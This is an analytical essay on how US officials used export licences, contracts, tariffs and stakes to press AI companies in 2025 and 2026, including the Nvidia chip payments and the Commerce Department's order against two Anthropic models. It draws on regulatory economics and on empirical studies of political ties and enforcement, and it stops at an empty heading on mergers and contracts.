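# Discretionary Government Leverage over AI Companies and Its Effect on Safety Oversight

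## What discretionary leverage is and how to judge its results

Officials have discretionary leverage when the law gives them wide choice over whether to grant or withhold something a company needs, and they use that choice to get something from the company. They hold such power over many industries. An airline needs certificates for its aircraft and a broadcaster needs approval to sell its stations, so the official who signs can ask for something first. In 2025 and 2026, US officials used this power over artificial intelligence companies, mostly through export licences, contracts and tariffs. The effect on safety depends on whether they used it to make companies reduce a danger or for some other purpose.

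The US Commerce Department's control over exports has done both. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could get licences to sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December he asked for 25 percent for the more advanced H200. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes his reason, which was that he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something". Such a payment does not reduce the risks of China having the chips.

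On June 12, 2026, ten months after the first announcement, the same department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a small automated filter that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

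Both cases are somewhat less clear-cut than this contrast suggests. Nvidia was to pay the government, and a government can reasonably want the public to share in the profits from a lucrative permission. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the hazard it fixed may have been small.

### Concessions, favours and rules

A lever is one such power, for example control over a permit or an export licence. A safety concession is a change a company makes, to its own disadvantage, that reduces a hazard to others. Anthropic's classifier is a safety concession if the bypass was a real hazard, because the classifier also flags more coding requests that are harmless, which annoys paying users. A quid pro quo is an exchange in which the company gives officials something unrelated to the lever's purpose. The nexus is the link between what officials demand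 and the purpose of the lever they use to demand it. Congress gave the Commerce Department its licensing power to serve national security and foreign policy, so a demand to keep hacking tools from foreign adversaries has a strong nexus, while a demand for a share of sales has a weak one.

A result can be both a safety concession and a quid pro quo. An antitrust official who cleared a merger in return for better safety testing would obtain both, since merger law exists to protect competition. Officials can also use leverage against safety measures. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Froman reports in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that the Pentagon's spokesman said the limits could jeopardize critical operations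 and that no company would dictate how the military makes its decisions. The nexus is arguably strong, because any buyer has an interest in the terms of use, but officials wanted to remove limits that the company defended on safety grounds.

A rule binds officials and companies alike. An agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a text that covers every company in its scope, and a company that objects can sue. Officials may not demand more from a company they dislike than the text requires. Congress put such a rule in the export statute, forbidding officials to charge any fee in connection with a licence application. *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that former export officials cited this ban as soon as the Nvidia arrangement became public, and that one of them called the arrangement's legal authority "murky".

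Legal scholars have several tests for how far an official act falls short of a rule. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) applies four of them to the June order. Publicity requires that people can know the law that governs them, but the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government. Prospectivity requires that people can adjust their conduct in advance, but almost nobody had expected export controls on a model already on sale. Legality requires officials to act only where they have clear authority, and Frazier doubts that they had it. Generality requires officials to treat like cases alike, but the order named one company even though its rivals also sold models with advanced cyber abilities.

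David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, makes a broader complaint about regulation by deal in *Regulation by deal comes to higher ed* (2025), a post on the law blog Balkinization about his university's settlement with the administration. He calls such deals "opaque in development, unpredictable in application" and open to corruption. He writes that a deal may still be right when the need is urgent, Congress has authorized it, and there is good reason to think its unpredictability will improve compliance. He thinks the rescues of the 2008 financial crisis arguably qualified.

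### The levers and who can review them

The table lists the main levers in the United States.

| Lever | What officials can withhold | Who decides | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger and antitrust decisions | Clearance to merge; a settlement that ends a lawsuit | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission; for foreign buyers, a committee of federal departments and the president | Federal courts, if the agency sues; a judge must approve Justice Department settlements; courts rarely disturb decisions on foreign buyers |
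| Permits and certificates | Permission to build, emit, connect to the grid or operate | Federal agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration; state and local regulators | Federal or state courts, usually once the agency has reached a final decision |
| Contracts | An award or renewal; eligibility to sell to the government at all | Contracting officers; officials with power to exclude a supplier | Government Accountability Office and Court of Federal Claims for disputed awards; federal courts for exclusions |
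| Export licences | Permission to send chips, software or know-how abroad, or to share them with foreign nationals | Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department, with other departments | Federal courts, for constitutional claims and plain breaches of the statute |
| Tariffs | An exemption or a lower rate | The president, often after a finding by the Commerce Department | Court of International Trade, which tends to defer on national security |
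| Ownership stakes | Grants, loans or orders, which officials trade for shares | The president and departments with money to invest | Courts, if someone with a right to sue does so; Congress, through its control of spending |
| Approval of corporate restructuring | Consent to change how a charity holds or controls a business | State attorneys general | State courts |

The right-hand column makes the checks look stronger than they are, because they depend on someone suing. A company that got what it wanted from a deal has no reason to sue. Outsiders often lack standing, the legal right to bring a case, because they cannot show that the deal harmed them in particular. Solomon and Zaring (2018) concluded for this reason in *Transactional Administration* that courts would seldom review a president's deals with business and that Congress could not easily supervise them either. Dong is more hopeful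 that someone could challenge the chip payments in court, and names rival chipmakers, American chip buyers and states that tax Nvidia as possible plaintiffs.

A company on the losing side may also decide that a lawsuit would take too long. Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court, and it had its models back in 18 days. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, suggests that other companies consider the same course, since talks may bring a faster and better outcome than litigation. That is probably sound advice for a client, but if companies follow it, judges may never rule on some of the most important uses of these powers.

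### Why AI companies are exposed, and why officials reach for levers

Few industries depend on as many official permissions as AI. Developers train their models on chips made mostly in Taiwan, so tariffs and export rules both affect their main input. Their data centers need land, grid connections and often air permits for generators. The federal government is a large customer, and much of the remaining demand is abroad. Export rules also apply inside a company's offices, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even on US soil. The June order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

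Delay is expensive too. Froman puts US firms' planned AI-related capital spending in 2026 at $650 billion or more, and a company that has borrowed to build loses money every month it waits for a permit or licence. Quartz (2026) called permission the most valuable thing in technology, ahead of models and chips. It reported that Nvidia had begun requiring Chinese buyers of the H200 to pay in full before shipment, with no refunds.

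The government is also tied to some companies through ownership. It took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, worth $8.9 billion, and paid for it with grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act (TLT, *AI sovereignty and the Intel precedent*). By November 2026, it held shares in 40 companies, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reported in June that the government might also take stakes in the major AI developers.

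Different agencies hold these levers, but officials can threaten to use them together. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that in October 2026 Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed in an interview to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. The Pentagon buys from these companies, while the Commerce Department runs export licensing, so a developer that quarrels with the Pentagon over a contract now has to think about its foreign sales as well.

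Officials who worry about a dangerous model have few other tools. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute that let an agency test a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, and hold it back if it failed. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, concluded that a full system of tracking and licensing would need new legislation, but that officials could get part of the way with older powers. It put the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry for national defense, at the top of its list, with export rules next. In May 2026, writers at Lawfare, a site on national security law, thought the Defense Production Act was unlikely to be a stable basis for mandatory review of models. They also dismissed two other statutes, including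 an emergency economic powers law that the institute's paper had found promising.

Some scholars would defend the use of levers even where Congress could write a rule. Wu (2011) argued in *Agency Threats* that threats suit an industry that is changing rapidly and where the facts are still unclear, a description that fits AI well. A rule written at such a time would commit the government to a guess for years, and doing nothing would give up public influence while the industry takes shape.

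Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replied that officials who lack facts have other options. They can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use the existing emergency procedure for urgent rules. He also objected that Wu credits regulators with more knowledge and public spirit than the evidence supports. One of Wu's examples was a 2004 speech in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told internet providers what freedoms to respect. The commission had no rule requiring this, but it soon took a "voluntary" $15,000 from a small telephone company that had allegedly ignored him.

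Brito is right that officials can open inquiries, but an inquiry does not stop a hazard that is already on the market, so Wu's argument is stronger in that case. Wu's defense applies to officials who do not yet know enough to write a rule, but only if their aim is to prevent a harm.

Opponents of regulation can unintentionally make officials rely more on discretionary leverage. In May 2026 the White House canceled the signing of an order on voluntary pre-release review about three hours before the ceremony, after objections that it might lead to licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned that without an established process the government would seek access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. On June 2 Trump signed a version that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The export order against Anthropic followed ten days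 later. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice, though Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions separate a case in which leverage reduced a hazard from one in which it bought something else.

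1. Did the demand concern the hazard that the lever exists to control?
2. Did the company promise something specific?
3. Did anyone outside the company check that it kept the promise?
4. Did the change outlast the threat?
5. Did officials or their allies gain anything else?

A yes to the question about the hazard shows only that the hazard is connected to the power officials used. Officials may use the right power against a trivial danger, as Anthropic believed they did in June, so the size of the hazard needs separate evidence.

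Specific promises matter because nobody can enforce a vague one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It would be hard to tell when a company had broken a promise to address risks, but a tester could check a promise to block a known technique by trying that technique.

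Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models by agreement with their developers, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong. This was an outside check, but the public learned the result from the company being tested, and the testers work for the department that had imposed the controls.

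The hardest thing to establish early on is whether a change will last. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, so the threat never fully ended, and good behavior under a threat is weak evidence of what would happen without one. Changes built into equipment or written into a court order or general rule are harder to undo than changes to company policy. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

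Gains on the side include money, publicity, loyalty and an advantage for a friend's business. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving the model of a rival in which his family has invested. Conner's example is hypothetical, but the Cato Institute (2026) noted reports in May that the administration was discussing equity deals with drone makers, including one in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is an investor and adviser. A payment to the Treasury also counts, but it is a lesser gain than a benefit to a private person because Congress can see the money and decide how to spend it.

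The answers do not add up to a score. Officials can secure a lasting repair and a favour in the same deal, and an assessment should then report both.

The famous cases are also a poor sample of how officials use their power. They became famous because somebody fought or complained, or because the sums were large. Much leverage leaves no public record, as when an official mentions a concern in a private meeting and the company changes its plans, or when a company complies before anyone asks. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August 2026 and declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what developers are expected to do under it. Even in public cases, the first account often comes from one side, as it did in June, when Anthropic broke the news.

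A company may also change its behavior after a threat for reasons unrelated to the threat. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. It might well have closed the gap that Amazon's researchers found without any order, though perhaps not in two weeks. Counting well-known successes and failures therefore can't show how often leverage works. An estimate has to cover all the companies under an official's power, including those that never made the news.

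## How a threat produces a concession, and how the concession is diverted

A company that makes a costly change before any law requires it often does so to avoid something worse. A background threat is the law, order or penalty that a company expects if it refuses a formally voluntary request. Economists worked out how much companies will concede to escape such threats by studying polluters, which have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with governments since the early 1990s. The same reasoning explains how an official with leverage over a company can obtain a real safety concession, and why the official often has room to ask for a favour as well.

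### What a company will pay to avoid a mandate

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built the basic model, and a year later they published a journal version, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator asks one company to cut its pollution. If the company refuses, the regulator goes to the legislature, which may or may not pass a mandate. The company therefore compares a certain cost with an uncertain one, and it accepts any agreement for which

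C(v) ≤ p × C(m)

Here v is the amount of pollution the company agrees to remove, and C(v) is the cost of removing it. A mandate would force the company to remove m, at a cost of C(m), and p is the probability that the legislature passes the mandate. If a mandate would cost the company $100 million and has an even chance of passing, the company will spend up to $50 million to prevent it.

The regulator also has to prefer an agreement to gambling on legislation. Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single company, some agreement always suits both sides. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives two reasons for this. Both sides value the certainty of an agreement, and the regulator avoids having to persuade the legislature.

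An example with invented numbers shows how weak the result can be. Suppose each unit of pollution removed is worth $2 million to the public, and removing v units costs the company v²/100 million dollars, so each unit costs more than the one before. The best policy for society is to remove 100 units, at a cost of $100 million, because any further unit would cost more than it is worth. If there is a 36 percent chance that the legislature will require this, the company will spend up to $36 million on an agreement, enough to remove 60 units.

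The regulator does equally well by agreeing to 20 units or by taking its chances with the legislature. Removing 20 units is worth $40 million and costs $4 million, a net gain of $36 million. The full mandate has a net gain of $100 million, so a 36 percent chance of it is also worth $36 million. Both sides would accept any figure between 20 and 60 units, and bargaining decides which one they sign. Even an agreement for 60 units leaves 40 units that were worth removing.

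Segerson and Miceli found that a more likely mandate generally produces a stronger agreement, and that a likely enough one can, but does not always, produce the best level. This is possible because a company that chooses its own methods may spend less to achieve the same result. In the illustration, if that freedom cut costs by 20 percent, the company would agree to remove all 100 units once the chance of a mandate reached 80 percent.

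*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a second firm that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, setting a low minimum safety standard for the second firm can lead the developer to invest less in safety, making the product less safe than it would be with no regulation. Better-chosen standards make the product safer and leave both firms better off, which may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

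### How companies and officials change the odds

A company responds to a threat according to how likely it thinks the threat is to be carried out. An official who cannot carry out a threat can still get results if the company thinks the official can, or that somebody else will act. Brito, a critic of agency threats, complained that legal scholars had long ignored policymaking by "completely unenforceable threats".

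A company can also make a mandate less likely by doing some of the clean-up early. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has to spend effort to get a mandate through, and a partial clean-up gives it less reason to try. This weakens the threat and the agreement that follows. They found that early clean-ups left society worse off when the two sides then signed an agreement, but better off when the regulator could only use legislation.

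Companies also fight mandates, and fighting costs money. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a legislature that always acts but lets the polluter's lobbying water down the law. A company keeps its agreement only if

C(v) ≤ d × [C(m) + x]

where x is what it would spend on lobbying and d is the value today of a dollar it would lose later. The lobbying bill makes refusal more expensive, so a company may accept an agreement stricter than the law it would otherwise have faced. The discount works the other way. Few of these agreements are legally binding, and the regulator can punish a company that breaks one only by going back to the legislature. A company that cares little about next year can sign and do nothing, simply to gain time. Glachant concludes that an agreement never reaches the best level for society, although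 it can still beat the law that lobbying would produce.

*Collective Environmental Agreements* (Millock and Salanié, 2000) estimates that a group of companies can keep a promise to cut emissions by 20 percent over ten years only if each discounts future profits by less than roughly 15 percent a year. Uncertainty about future government policy makes the promise harder to keep. This is a serious problem for AI, where both the technology and federal policy can change within months.

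When a threat covers a whole industry, companies can leave the work of meeting the regulator's demand to each other. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson 2003) gives an example with two identical companies that emit 10 units each. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and threatens a tax of $4 a unit. If both companies cut two units, they earn $96 each, compared with $64 under the tax. If one refuses, the other still does better to cut all four units alone and earn $84 than to face the tax, while the refuser earns $100. One company therefore makes the whole reduction, which meets the target but costs more in total than if the two had shared it.

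Unlike the threat of a general law, a threat to one company's licence or contract avoids this problem, because a refusal hurts only the company that refuses. The disadvantage is that rivals with the same hazard may do nothing, as the June order against Anthropic allowed.

Somebody also has to check that companies keep their promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, found that an industry agreement could be more efficient than a tax only if its members paid for enforcement and their enforcer could monitor better, or punish harder, than the government. They also reported that voluntary approaches in earlier models were most likely to work under a strong threat, and that the limited evidence from real programs was mostly consistent with this. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*,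 reports that some scholars share this view but adds that threats raise problems that financial incentives do not.

### What remains after the safety fix

In the pollution model, the law can at worst make the company do the clean-up the regulator wanted, so the threat is never worth more than the cost of dealing with the hazard. Discretionary levers have no such limit, because an official who holds up an export licence or a data center permit threatens a company with lost sales or months of delay. Those losses may be unrelated to the cost of making its product safe.

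Suppose a company believes there is a 40 percent chance that officials will use a lever that would cost it $500 million. Its expected loss is 0.4 × $500 million, or $200 million, and it will pay up to that amount to remove the threat. If the safety fix that officials want costs $30 million, they could claim up to $170 million more in some other form. The table applies the same 40 percent chance to four invented companies, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

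| Company | Loss if officials use the lever | Expected loss | Cost of the safety fix | Left for other demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large exposure, cheap fix | 500 | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| Small exposure, same hazard and fix | 50 | 20 | 30 | Nothing; it refuses the fix |
| Large exposure, no hazard | 500 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Large exposure, expensive hazard | 500 | 200 | 300 | Nothing; it refuses the fix |

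Officials' leverage depends on the company's exposure, not on the hazard. They have the most room to ask for favours from the large company that poses no danger. They cannot get a $30 million fix from the small company, even though its product is as dangerous as the first company's. To change the answer of either company that refuses, they would have to raise the chance of carrying out the threat to 60 percent.

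The $170 million is the most officials could take. An honest official may accept only the fix, or ask for more safety, such as outside testing. But the company cares mainly about the total cost, so it has little reason to resist a favour within that limit. The two sides may even agree to leave the hazard unfixed, because the company would rather do a $20 million favour than pay for a $30 million fix, and an official who values the favour more than the fix will accept it. The public then bears the risk, and neither side has any reason to complain.

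Nvidia's terms seem to be based more on what the company had at stake than on the risk of the sales, because Trump asked for a larger share of revenue on the more advanced chip, from which Nvidia could presumably expect to earn more. Officials could answer that this chip is also more dangerous in Chinese hands, but charging for that risk would make more sense if the money or the licence terms helped reduce it.

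A company will make a concession only if it believes that doing so will end the threat. The economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller studied a similar problem in a 1994 comparison of telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone company invests in cables that it can't move elsewhere, so a government free to change the rules can impose worse terms on it once the cables are laid. Levy and Spiller argued that private investment depends on three restraints: limits on the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing the regulatory system, and institutions able to enforce both.

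Unlimited discretion therefore makes an official's promises less credible. Suppose the company in the first row thinks there is a 20 percent chance that officials will use the lever even after it concedes. Conceding then lowers the risk from 40 percent to 20 percent and is worth only $100 million. If the company thinks that conceding changes nothing, it will not pay even for the $30 million fix. Officials who want safety get more of it by tying the threat to a condition the company can meet. Lutnick's terms for Anthropic in June partly did this, but the commitments were vague enough that he could decide whether the company had broken them.

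### Who takes the remainder

Fleckinger and Glachant assume a regulator who wants only what is best for the public, so nobody in their model diverts the concession. They acknowledge the objection that the best policy might then be to abolish the legislature and give the regulator all the power. Glachant mentions one model, by Hansen, in which the regulator has a political bias. An agreement can then arise because the regulator and the polluter want the same thing, and it lets them both avoid a better law.

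Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry", and *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the passage as the seminal statement of the idea. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which were looser where farmers owned many trucks. A captured official would not insist on the $30 million fix, or would choose a version that only the largest companies could afford.

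Capture can happen without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists gaps in expertise, people who move between agencies and industry, and control over the agenda as common routes. AI is especially vulnerable to the first, because developers know far more about their models than anyone in government does.

Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that Stigler had overstated industry's influence over regulation. A politician who wants votes has to limit opposition from consumers, so he divides the gains from regulation among several groups. On this view, an official with leverage over an AI company would get some safety for the public and leave the company some of its profit, in proportions that depend on who can vote, organize or donate.

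In 1987 Fred McChesney described rent extraction, in which officials threaten a company with a loss so that it will pay them, in money or favours, not to impose it. In one of his examples, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to write rules for used-car sales. Dealers then spent heavily on lobbying against the resulting rule, and Congress vetoed it in 1982. McChesney saw the order and the veto as two halves of one transaction. Rent extraction is hard to detect because, when it works, the company pays and no law results.

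*Politicians and Firms*, a 1994 paper by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, describes politicians who want companies to employ more people than they need, because workers vote. Politicians can get this by controlling a company or by subsidizing it. A company may gain from such a deal at taxpayers' expense. An official who trades a subsidy for an announcement of new jobs would be doing the same thing.

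If Stigler is right about an industry, its leading firms should want to keep their regulator, but if McChesney is right, they should want the threat gone. The behavior of AI companies gives some support to each view. A follower of Stigler could see Anthropic's call for strong regulation as a way to burden smaller rivals. But Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have very seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

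Ball thinks the larger danger is the number of other groups that would want something from a central AI regulator. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, among others. The regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" where any of them could press for limits that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check what an AI system produces. The remainder in the table might then go to groups that neither Stigler nor McChesney had in mind.

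In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss warned that people often allege capture without proving it. An industry's satisfaction with a decision is weak evidence of capture, because good decisions can also please an industry. They asked critics to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. Baxter (2012) reached a similar view of American banking. He thought that even the relationship between large banks and their regulators was much more complicated than capture.

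A company that gives money after a threat may be paying for relief, which would be rent extraction, but it may also have given before the threat. Studies of political connections can compare companies that gave with similar ones that didn't, which isn't possible with a single case.

### Whether officials should threaten companies at all

In a 1997 article, the law professor Lars Noah criticized what he called administrative arm-twisting, in which an agency threatens to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit so that a company will "voluntarily" accept something the agency could not order directly. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration had no power to order a drug recall, but a manufacturer that needed the agency's approval for its next product had good reason to agree to one. Such a company seldom sues. Noah called the use of threats an "intractable problem" because officials with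 this much discretion are so difficult to control.

Wu quotes that phrase to disagree with it. He rejects the presumption that threats are a symptom of a broken rulemaking process and defends their use in new and fast-changing industries, though he finds them much harder to justify in mature ones.

Wu and Noah disagree partly because they have different situations in mind. Wu is describing an agency that does not yet know what to require, while Noah is describing one that knows what it wants but has no authority to order it. Both descriptions fit the June order against Anthropic, since the hazard was new, the facts were in dispute, and Frazier doubted that the Commerce Department had the legal power it used. Wu's argument supports quick action on the bypass, but it does not justify letting the department choose any condition it likes for lifting the controls.

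Wu's defense also has no clear end date for AI. He expects officials to move to ordinary rules as an industry settles, but AI may not settle for many years, and officials could cite uncertainty the whole time. Noah's position has a gap too. Dickinson points out that decades of added procedure have made ordinary rulemaking so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it, and that the public has a harder time holding them to account for the informal guidance and enforcement they use instead.

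Dickinson proposes relying on the general law of injury, contract and fraud, which courts already apply to everyone, including people the government dislikes. This would remove many of the government's levers. But courts mostly act after the harm is done, which is too late for some of the dangers that worry AI researchers. Ball, who also distrusts a central regulator, thinks that policing misuse alone would leave law enforcement chasing thousands of frauds while the model's developer had little duty to prevent them.

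Some writers now treat a powerful AI regulator as a danger in itself. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a warning system modelled on bank supervision, in which developers would report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator and safeguards would tighten as models became more capable. Mehta adds that capture "has an inverse", in which the coordinator abuses its power over developers. It could use safety reports to spy on them, press them to help intelligence agencies, order secret access to their systems or punish those out of political favour. A hostile government could inherit, unchanged, a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily under a friendly one.

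Mehta's remedies include a legal ban on using the reports for other purposes, review by judges, and a date on which the coordinator's powers lapse unless the legislature renews them. These would narrow what officials may ask for and so shrink the remainder they can claim. Mehta still counts abuse by the state as a limitation of any design with a central coordinator.

Ball would go further and take the job away from a single agency. Under his proposal, private bodies would compete to certify developers, and developers that joined voluntarily would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. A statute would set that protection in advance, so no official could demand more in return from a company with more to lose. But government would still decide which private bodies may certify, and an official who wanted a favour could pressure the certifiers instead.

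## What studies find when officials have discretion

Researchers test whether political ties affect official decisions by comparing hundreds or thousands of decisions about companies with and without such ties. They usually measure ties by campaign donations, lobbying or the earlier careers of executives. Most of this work is about favouritism, such as who gets a tariff exemption, a quick merger review or a generous contract. Two studies deal with safety directly, one of hazardous industries in China and one of American nuclear plants.

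### Political ties and safety enforcement

In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) counted 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013 at publicly listed Chinese companies in the industries that the national work-safety agency watches most closely, including coal mining, chemicals and construction. They classed a company as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, a vice-mayor or an official of similar or higher rank. Connected companies had 0.084 worker deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the other companies.

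Connected companies were also larger and more often owned by the state, so this comparison is not quite fair. After adjusting for size, ownership, industry and province, Fisman and Wang still found a death rate about three times as high at connected companies. Among companies that gained or lost a connected executive during those years, the rate was more than twice as high in the years they had one.

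The explanation seems to be light enforcement before an accident. In years without a death, newspapers reported no major safety violations at connected companies, but reported them in 4.6 percent of cases at comparable unconnected companies. The numbers are small and the difference could be chance. Regulators also fined connected companies for pollution in 7 percent of years, compared with 17 percent for unconnected companies. Once workers had died, the connections stopped helping, and the rate of reported safety violations was about 16 percent in both groups. Connected companies were more profitable overall, and Fisman and Wang think savings on safety could explain a good part of the difference.

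Starting with Guangdong in 2005, some provinces made the promotion of safety regulators and other local officials depend on keeping deaths below a set ceiling. This gave officials a stronger reason to use their existing powers over companies, but no new powers. Deaths were falling across China at the time, but after a province adopted such a rule they fell by 86 percent at connected companies and by only 30 percent at the others. In the statistical model, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

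While safety improved, pollution enforcement against connected companies may have weakened. In provinces with the promotion rules, regulators fined connected companies for pollution about 15 percentage points less often than other companies. Provinces without the rules had almost no such difference. Fisman and Wang suspect that companies moved their influence from safety to pollution, although the difference in fines weakens in their strictest test.

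All of this evidence is observational, and Fisman and Wang consider other explanations for it. A company about to start dangerous work might hire a former mayor to deal with the consequences, in which case the danger would explain the connection. Fisman and Wang reply that investors would then react calmly to accidents at such companies, but in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' shares fell by over 8 percent relative to those of unconnected ones. Companies might also hide deaths, but the gap between connected and unconnected companies was just as large for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to conceal.

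Fisman and Wang cite a 2014 study by Dong and colleagues of employee benefits at private Chinese companies, which offers some evidence for the opposite view, that former politicians care more about workers than businessmen do. How far any of this applies to the United States is also hard to know, because a donation there is a much weaker tie than having a former mayor as an executive.

*Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005) compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. It found that plants owned by larger donors complied less with the rules, and that the commission monitored them less.

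Gordon and Hafer argue that a company that spends heavily on politics shows the regulator it is willing to fight a decision politically. An agency with limited staff and budget then has reason to focus on other companies, even if no one is doing anyone a favour. Their model also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending, but the data gave this only qualified support.

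The study covers only 63 plants, and it measures compliance, not accidents, so its findings concern risk rather than actual harm. Large and small utilities may also differ in ways that affect both their donations and their safety records. Still, a regulator that inspects the least compliant plants the least is failing to use its inspection power for its intended purpose.

### Tariff exemptions

The tariff evidence is about favouritism, but it comes closest to the kind of decision AI companies now face. From 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs on about $550 billion a year of Chinese imports and let companies apply for exemptions for individual products. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided alone, without effective oversight. It was supposed to consider whether a tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available elsewhere, and whether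 it was strategically important to China.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, matched 7,015 tariff exemption applications from listed companies with the companies' political spending in the 2016 election cycle. The spending came before the tariffs, so companies are unlikely to have given the money to escape them. The office approved 14.6 percent of the applications. A company that had given one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) more than average to Republicans was 3.94 percentage points more likely to win approval. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered the chance by 3.40 points, and more lobbying raised it by 2.15 points.

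The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most telling result. Lobbyists can legitimately help an application by giving officials useful information, but it is hard to see how that would explain why donating to Democrats hurt one. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials were rewarding friends and punishing opponents. Investors seem to have expected this favoritism. When the office approved an application from a company whose donations leaned least toward Republicans, the company's shares rose about 2 percent over five days, while approvals for companies that leaned most toward Republicans brought no rise.

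Applications that met the official criteria did better, so officials did not ignore the criteria. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending there would have been about 928 approvals instead of 1,022. The difference is net of applications that failed because of donations to Democrats. Exemptions were a clumsy way to help one company because each covered every importer of the same product, including the company's rivals.

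The same administration ran another exemption programme in 2018, for tariffs on steel and aluminium, with a different result. The Commerce Department published the applications, let other companies object and worked under an inspector general. Across 14,671 requests, Fotak and colleagues found no relation between political spending and approval. They credit the oversight, which is plausible, but the department approved 89 percent of the requests, so officials had less room to favour political allies.

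Before 2018, companies that wanted relief from a tariff usually went to Congress. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free*, studied bills to suspend tariffs on particular goods between 1999 and 2006. They found that, even after accounting for lobbying, a suspension was less likely when more competing American producers opposed it. A single objection in Congress could stop such a bill, so rivals needed only one sympathetic lawmaker to block it. Rivals had no such veto over exemptions when the Trade Representative's office decided alone.

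The China tariff study covers only about 13 percent of applications, because smaller private companies do not publish the necessary data. It also covers only one administration, as its authors acknowledge in a brief for the Cato Institute. Companies that hired lobbyists with ties to the Trump administration had a better chance of an exemption, but companies that donated to Trump's 2017 inauguration did not.

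### Mergers and contracts

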